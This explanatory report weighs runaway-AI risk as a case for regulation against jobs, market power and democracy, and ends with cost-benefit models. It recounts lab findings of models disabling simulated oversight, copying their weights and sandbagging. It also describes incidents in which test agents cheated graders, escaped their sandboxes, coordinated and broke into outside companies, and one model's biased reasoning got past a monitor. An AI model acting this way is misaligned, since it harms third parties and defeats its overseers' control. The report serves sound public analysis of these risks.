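# Runaway AI as a reason for oversight, and how it is weighed against jobs, market power and democracy

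## What a runaway AI is and what oversight means

A runaway AI is an AI system that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off. Researchers and officials usually call this danger loss of control. It has become one of the main arguments for regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many critics of those companies think regulators should instead start with the effects AI already has on jobs, competition and democratic government.

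Both positions came out within a few days in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed within nine hours.

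Two days later, Lennard (2026) responded in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calling talk of existential risk (the danger of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing the ability to shape its future) "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". On the same day, Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people worse guides to its future. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went further in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accusing company heads of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves.

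These critics object for different reasons. Gebru doubts that the systems are nearly as capable as executives claim, so evidence about capabilities could in principle change the argument. Lennard objects to how executives use such claims, whatever they believe, and no test result would settle that objection.

### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of runaway AI differ widely in how much they require. The one with the broadest backing is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence. Governments mandated the review at their 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The definition covers only scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining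 control would be extremely costly or impossible.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses a broader definition. Its wording, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It does not specify whether they could regain that ability. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares with the other definitions, is broader still. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough, including operating beyond the scope that the designers intended. Read literally, that covers a good deal of ordinary software failure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) makes the same point about loose usage, noting that a chatbot that gets round one of its own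 guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event.

A term this broad is a poor guide to when anyone should act, and Stix and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research worry that it encourages people to raise false alarms. They collected 12 scenarios from the literature and placed them by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop), using economic damage as a stand-in for both. The mildest cases, which they call Deviation, cause some harm but are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

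That scale omits outcomes that could be permanent but leave everyone alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts one of these, the complete marginalisation of humanity, among the possibilities. Stix and colleagues excluded such disempowerment from the scale because it was too uncertain to place.

Loss of control can vary in speed as well as severity. Older writing on AI safety treated it as a threshold, with a capable enough system either under human control or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this active kind, in which a system undermines the people supervising it, from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for decisions until they no longer really make them. One clinical study in the report gives a small example of the passive kind. Three months after their clinic introduced AI support, clinicians had become about 6% worse at finding tumours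 without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) concludes more generally that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. A separate literature calls this gradual version "gradual disempowerment", but most legislation and most of the public argument concern the sudden version.

### How control would fail, step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) clearly sets out the usual argument for the sudden version as a chain of claims.

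A runaway AI starts with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. One cause is the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes an agent that developers rewarded for points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race. Instead, it circled endlessly, collecting points. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the intended one is sensible. Researchers trained another agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

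A misaligned system that stops when told to is only a nuisance, so the argument also depends on what philosophers call instrumental convergence. This is the claim that, whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the goal from being changed. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine for making paper clips, which takes over resources from everything else and then treats the people trying to stop it as an obstacle. Even without malice or a survival instinct, it would resist them because it can't make paper clips when switched off.

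Brookings accepts that AI models are tools that do nothing until somebody tells them to, but still regards the danger as real because somebody can give a powerful system a badly specified task. The argument that AI isn't dangerous because it waits for instructions is stronger for systems that answer one question and stop than for agents left to work towards a goal for days.

If AI can do the research that produces more capable AI, each generation helps to build its successor faster. This is called recursive self-improvement, and the argument is that it leads to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That judgement is now out of date. AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei wrote in *Policy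 on the AI Exponential*, and the September essay names AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main cause of faster progress since the summer. Nobody knows how far the process can compound. Exponential growth in a finite system has to stop somewhere, as Brookings also points out, but that could be well short of superintelligence or far beyond it.

In the last step, correction fails. People notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to retrain it or shut it down. But its intermediate goals give it reason to avoid both, and if it plans better than its operators, it can prepare for these attempts.

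Researchers disagree about how capable a runaway AI would have to be. Some require superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Amodei fears an outcome that requires much less than the full chain and does not depend on superintelligence. Within six to twelve months of the essay, a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more skilled might hold the whole internet in a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, that would be bounded loss of control, provided people could eventually clear the machines.

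The chain can also fail at more points than its critics or defenders usually mention. The Safety Report names three conditions for active loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them against its supervisors, and somebody has deployed it where it can do harm. The third depends on human decisions about what the system connects to and what it may do without asking. A customer-service chatbot with no access to cloud computing cannot copy itself onto rented servers, whatever its goals. But deployment can also be dangerous when the system has no misaligned goals. Stix and colleagues expect that even a perfectly aligned system would sometimes malfunction, and a malfunction in a power grid or a weapons system could start a loss of control.

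Deliberate misuse, in which an AI does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm, is a separate danger from loss of control, though the two are often mentioned together. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who took an AI system for designing medicines, reversed its purpose, and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A developer tries to prevent misuse by refusing dangerous requests and keeping out dangerous customers, but to guard against loss of control it has to watch the model itself, even when nobody outside has asked for anything bad. The two dangers overlap when a person deliberately builds or instructs an AI system to escape control. The Safety Report's experts take this case seriously but admit they cannot say how common the motive is.

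### From Turing to the extinction statement

The idea is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk published only after his death, Alan Turing said he expected machines eventually to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, although the machines in the novel never do. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. This is now the first step in the argument. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

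Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas with the claim about intermediate goals, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had worked out in 2008, and gave the argument roughly its present form. At the time, the discussion was still among academics and technologists.

That changed in 2023, the year Vinge's thirty years ended. In March the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Two months later hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They wanted governments and companies to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Lennard considers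 the world's efforts against pandemics and nuclear war a poor baseline to aspire to.

The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Governments responded by putting AI safety at the centre of international meetings in 2023 and 2024, but turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025.

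### What oversight can mean

Oversight is any outside check on AI developers, so a company's promise to itself does not count. This is why Gebru can accuse executives of dodging oversight in the same weeks that they ask for more of it. Oversight obligations differ greatly in how much they burden developers and in how sure legislators must be of the danger before imposing them.

Disclosure is the mildest form of oversight. The developer has to publish what it knows about its models, such as risk assessments and test results, but the public has to trust that this information is accurate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts a duty to assess risks first among five principles for legislation, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends transparency about capabilities and limitations.

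Incident reporting requires developers to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report. The dispute over definitions matters here because a wide definition gives officials more trivial reports than they can handle, while under a narrow one the first report might come too late to be useful.

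Outside testing means that oversight doesn't rely on the developer's own account. In Amodei's version, evaluators from independent organisations work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has volunteered for this, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and only a legal duty would make the check binding. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

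Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it releases a model, or even before it trains one, as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. This moves the burden of proof to the developer. But the regulator needs a standard for granting licences, and the Safety Report acknowledges that it is still difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are justified.

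Enforced delay is the strictest form of oversight, since it can hold back a developer that has broken no rule and failed no test. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Senator Bernie Sanders would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

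### The concerns that compete with it

The harms that critics want regulators to address first fall into three groups, of which labour is the most familiar. Studies in the United States and Denmark have found no effect of AI on total employment, but other research in the Safety Report finds that since late 2022 employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown.

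People concerned about market power worry that a few firms control the technology, and suspect that safety rules would strengthen that control. When the four company heads endorsed a slowdown, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "another bid for regulatory capture", in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

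The third family concerns democracy, including who takes part in the debate about AI. In a 2023 editorial that Swoboda and colleagues summarise, the journal *Nature* objected that doomsday scenarios let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and regulation, while other people who will have to live with the results are not heard.

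## What has been observed of AI systems acting outside human control

Until July 2026, it was reasonable to call runaway AI speculative, because almost all the evidence came from laboratories, where researchers had set up the situation and often pushed the model towards the behaviour they were looking for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected the best of this evidence in February. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Some models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release. But these attempts were crude, and most either failed or were caught by researchers.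 Agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer.

The report's experts saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes them calling the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control, and nobody can yet tell whether behaviour seen in small experiments would carry over to stronger systems in real use.

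### Break-ins during tests

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, left one another messages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Then they took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

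Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. They did it while trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read about the test online and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the agents spent days on the attack without raising their scores. OpenAI compares this to the racing-game agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race.

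Not every agent joined in. Some left after writing that the activity was unethical. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead.

People were slow to see what was happening. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. The alarm that led investigators to the break-in came on 19 July. OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

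METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, also published a 91-page outside analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks when staff missed the early signs. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses.

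The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests, ran the test environment. The instructions told the models that it was not connected to the internet, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, so the models got out without breaking through any barrier. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model.

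Anthropic has since taken back part of that. In a later assessment, it reported a fourth incident, from January, and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The company is most worried about a case in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing malicious code in a public software library, from which fifteen outside systems installed it.

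Anthropic's researchers tested how much that stated belief mattered by restarting the model from points within the episode and editing what it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes two faults, recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning that favours carrying on.

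Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor also accepted the model's biased reasoning that everything was simulated, and it raised no alarm.

A different Claude model did stop its attack once it recognised that the target was real, and in July Anthropic took some comfort from this. But when researchers reran the episode, the model continued attacking most of the time.

Meta's disclosure came in early August and gives much less detail. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports the company's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the model had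 signs that its target was real, which was the important question in Anthropic's case.

Irregular built the tests in both Anthropic's cases and Meta's, so they are not wholly independent evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a bad connection can't explain that case.

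### How far the incidents support the fear

Veiga notes that people had disabled some guardrails in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. In the tests, the models were also told to hack something. These incidents are not a reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to break into a company's systems during routine work.

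The evidence is less reassuring about developers, who switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. A new model therefore runs without safeguards before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Other people can run models without safeguards too, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

The incidents were rare. Anthropic's four came from seven runs. After finding the fourth, it widened its search to about 481 million records, used software to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as bad. But a developer that runs models hundreds of millions of times will see rare behaviour, and a single bad run can cause harm.

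The fear of runaway AI rests on a chain of claims. The evidence is now good for the first, since the systems did pursue something other than what their developers intended, but patchy for the rest. There is slight evidence for the second claim, that AI systems tend to acquire resources whatever their final goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Anthropic saw nothing similar, and its models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

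The last step, in which correction fails, did not occur. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the main model's weights away. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight or hide evidence, and no model copied itself out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, and by that definition nobody lost it. Under the EU's broader wording, one could argue that OpenAI lost control for a week or more. The incidents look like Deviation, the mildest class on the severity scale of Stix and colleagues.

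Anthropic's incidents weaken some of the reassurance in the February report. The report's experts had found that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, but the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. When Mythos 5 failed to get the phone number it needed for an identity check, it found a way to register without one.

Anthropic has also run an experiment on the cause, which in some ways is better evidence than the incidents because it includes a comparison. Models learn partly by trial and error in training exercises, some of which have flaws that let a model score well by cheating. Researchers trained a model on 80 real exercises with this flaw. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far. So ordinary mistakes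 in training can produce a model that does serious harm for a better score, even without anything like a wish for power. However, the attacks were simulated, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

Newer models still take harmful actions, though less often. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. The later models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

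*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work that tracks warning signs such as systems copying themselves, resisting shutdown or improving the software they run on. A model that did these things outside a laboratory, while people were trying to stop it, would be much stronger evidence of danger than anything companies disclosed in the summer.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

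The fear also depends on how quickly AI improves, since people have less time to correct a system's faults if its successor arrives sooner. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

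*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study in which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

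The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

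METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that a trend about a year old, and of uncertain size, will continue despite whatever difficulties come next. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Better measurements may not resolve this soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

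METR treats faster research and danger as separate questions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

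Google DeepMind's evidence from October points the other way. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This suggests that the share of code AI writes is not a reliable measure of research speed. If people still have to decide what to try and whether it worked, they can remain the slowest part of the process however fast AI writes the code.

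In an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October finding. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, although in this case the company also did the measuring. For now, there is evidence of a probable acceleration of uncertain size at one laboratory, while another measured none a month earlier.

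### What experts expect

No incident or measurement so far gives a probability of catastrophe, so people ask experts. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

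This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few executives and enthusiasts worry about extinction. But the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a 12% chance counts among the worried half, so a headline about extinction would misrepresent their view.

Small changes of wording matter too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of respondents to an earlier survey by AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's, put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Opinions may have shifted between the surveys, but people also like round numbers, and those who answered exactly 10% count toward "at least 10%" but not "above 10%".

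A survey in an April 2026 feature in *Nature* reportedly found that only 3% of AI scientists ranked extinction as their top worry. That finding is compatible with Grace's result, because somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance can reasonably be more worried about a harm that is already happening.

Of the 111 respondents to Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Field defines artificial general intelligence as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about.

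Field examined why experts disagree and found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off a badly behaved one. Those in the other see AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable, and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim about intermediate goals that much of the argument depends on.

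Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better. But people who already worry may be the ones who learn the vocabulary, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less about practical machine learning. The sample is weak, since only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The summer's break-ins came after the survey and bear directly on the "tool" view, because OpenAI's agents did things no one had told them to do, even though they had no goals of their own in any deep sense.

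Individual estimates vary even more than the surveys do, partly because people are estimating different things.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone | Alexander |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | Alexander |
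| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity | Alexander |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | 10% | Human extinction from AI within a decade | Veiga |
| Yann LeCun, neural network pioneer | Effectively zero | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |

Christiano's figure applies only once human-level AI exists. In November 2026 he dropped that condition, telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). That warning is more urgent, but "high" is not a specific probability, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

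All these figures are opinions, because the arrival of superintelligence has no track record like those used to estimate the risk of house fires or check weather forecasts. Nobody can therefore show that Hinton's range is better calibrated than LeCun's near-zero. The estimates still carry some information, because the people who give them know how the systems work and several have changed their minds against their own interests. A regulator who uses them would still be deciding under uncertainty. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, Christiano's deadline, that won't prove the risk was low.

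## The argument for acting before the danger is proven

A government does not need a reliable probability of disaster to have a reason to act on runaway AI. The usual case for acting early has four premises:

1. The harm would be vast.
2. Nobody could reverse it.
3. It might come before clear evidence of the danger does.
4. The companies competing to build AI would not bear its full cost, so they will accept more risk than the public would.

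If all four are true, a government that waits for proof could easily wait too long, and it can't count on the companies to be careful enough in the meantime.

The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals and courts already use similarly uneven burdens of proof. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that people have to be extremely sure before they set aside the risk of extinction, but need much less evidence to take it seriously.

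Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as a cautionary tale. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that they put it at about 1 in 100. The comparison with AI is imperfect, as Price admits, because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI that people fear most.

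### Whether the premises hold

Much of what people call loss of control would fall far short of human extinction. The network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears, for example, might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would justify a serious effort at prevention, but not the spending that people defend by pointing to extinction.

Extinction is irreversible by definition, but no AI incident so far has been. Some steps short of disaster also can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

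The premise about evidence is harder to judge. The summer's break-ins gave a warning before any catastrophe, which suggests clear evidence may well come in time. But OpenAI's staff saw early signs in late May and did not understand them until July. If AI is speeding up its own development, the time between the first good warning and the first really dangerous system will also get shorter.

The premise about companies looks the strongest. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others. It does have reasons for caution, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge in *Radical Optionality*, because its executives would die in an extinction like everyone else and it has a reputation to protect. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the race between laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice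 leaves all of them worse off. Each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would not prevent whatever is going to happen, so it might as well keep racing.

A selection effect makes this worse. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that the developer most likely to deploy a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. Even if the typical company judged the risk correctly, the public's safety would still depend on the judgement of the most optimistic one.

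### What a safety measure is worth

To see how much a government should be willing to spend, one can use a simple rule from cost-benefit analysis. A measure pays if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of disaster, r is the share of that chance the measure removes, L is the loss if disaster happens, and C is the cost of the measure.

American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules. They get such figures from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. At $10 million per life, L is $3,350 trillion for 335 million Americans.

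Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is 1%, and a law would cut that chance by a tenth. The law is worth having at any cost below $3.35 trillion, or $10,000 per American. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the same law is worth $335 million, or $1 per American.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Share removed (r) | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $3.35 trillion |
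| 1% | 0.1% | $33.5 billion |
| 0.01% | 10% | $33.5 billion |
| One in a million | 10% | $335 million |
| One in a million | 0.1% | $3.35 million |

The result depends mostly on the two probabilities. The US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life, about $7 million to $16.5 million, changes the answer by a factor of a little over two. Counting everyone on Earth at the American rate would multiply it by about 24. But individual estimates of p run from effectively zero to 99%.

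r may be even less certain, because nobody has measured how much any AI law reduces the risk of extinction. The effects of a law against a present harm are easier to predict, as critics stress. r could also be negative. A law that held back careful developers and let a careless one take the lead would increase the danger, and a larger L would then make the law worse.

Price's low threshold seems to justify less action in these terms. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. At a probability of one in 10 million, a law that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $34 million. That is enough to justify funding a good research programme, but not an expensive law that holds back an industry.

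Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a real list of policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only American lives, at $7 million each, they value that reduction at $1.27 trillion. They then assume that governments pay all the costs at the start and get the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to people alive today.

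They deliberately leave out future generations. If the loss of everyone who might ever live counts in full, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in risk, and no democratic government could keep voters' support for such a policy.

But their estimate of the risk reduction is mostly intuition. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would go toward countering biological threats, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their conservative method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about one in 65,000. This is a modest requirement, but the AI policies they list are research into safety and governance, and a law that slowed development would cost much more.

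### Jones's estimate

The best-known economic estimate for AI alone is much larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, and many experts think the mortality risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits that nobody has shown the 4% was the right amount.

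In Jones's model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it on safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The risk depends on the amount spent, x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

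With these numbers, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if the calculation includes the welfare of as many future people as are alive now.

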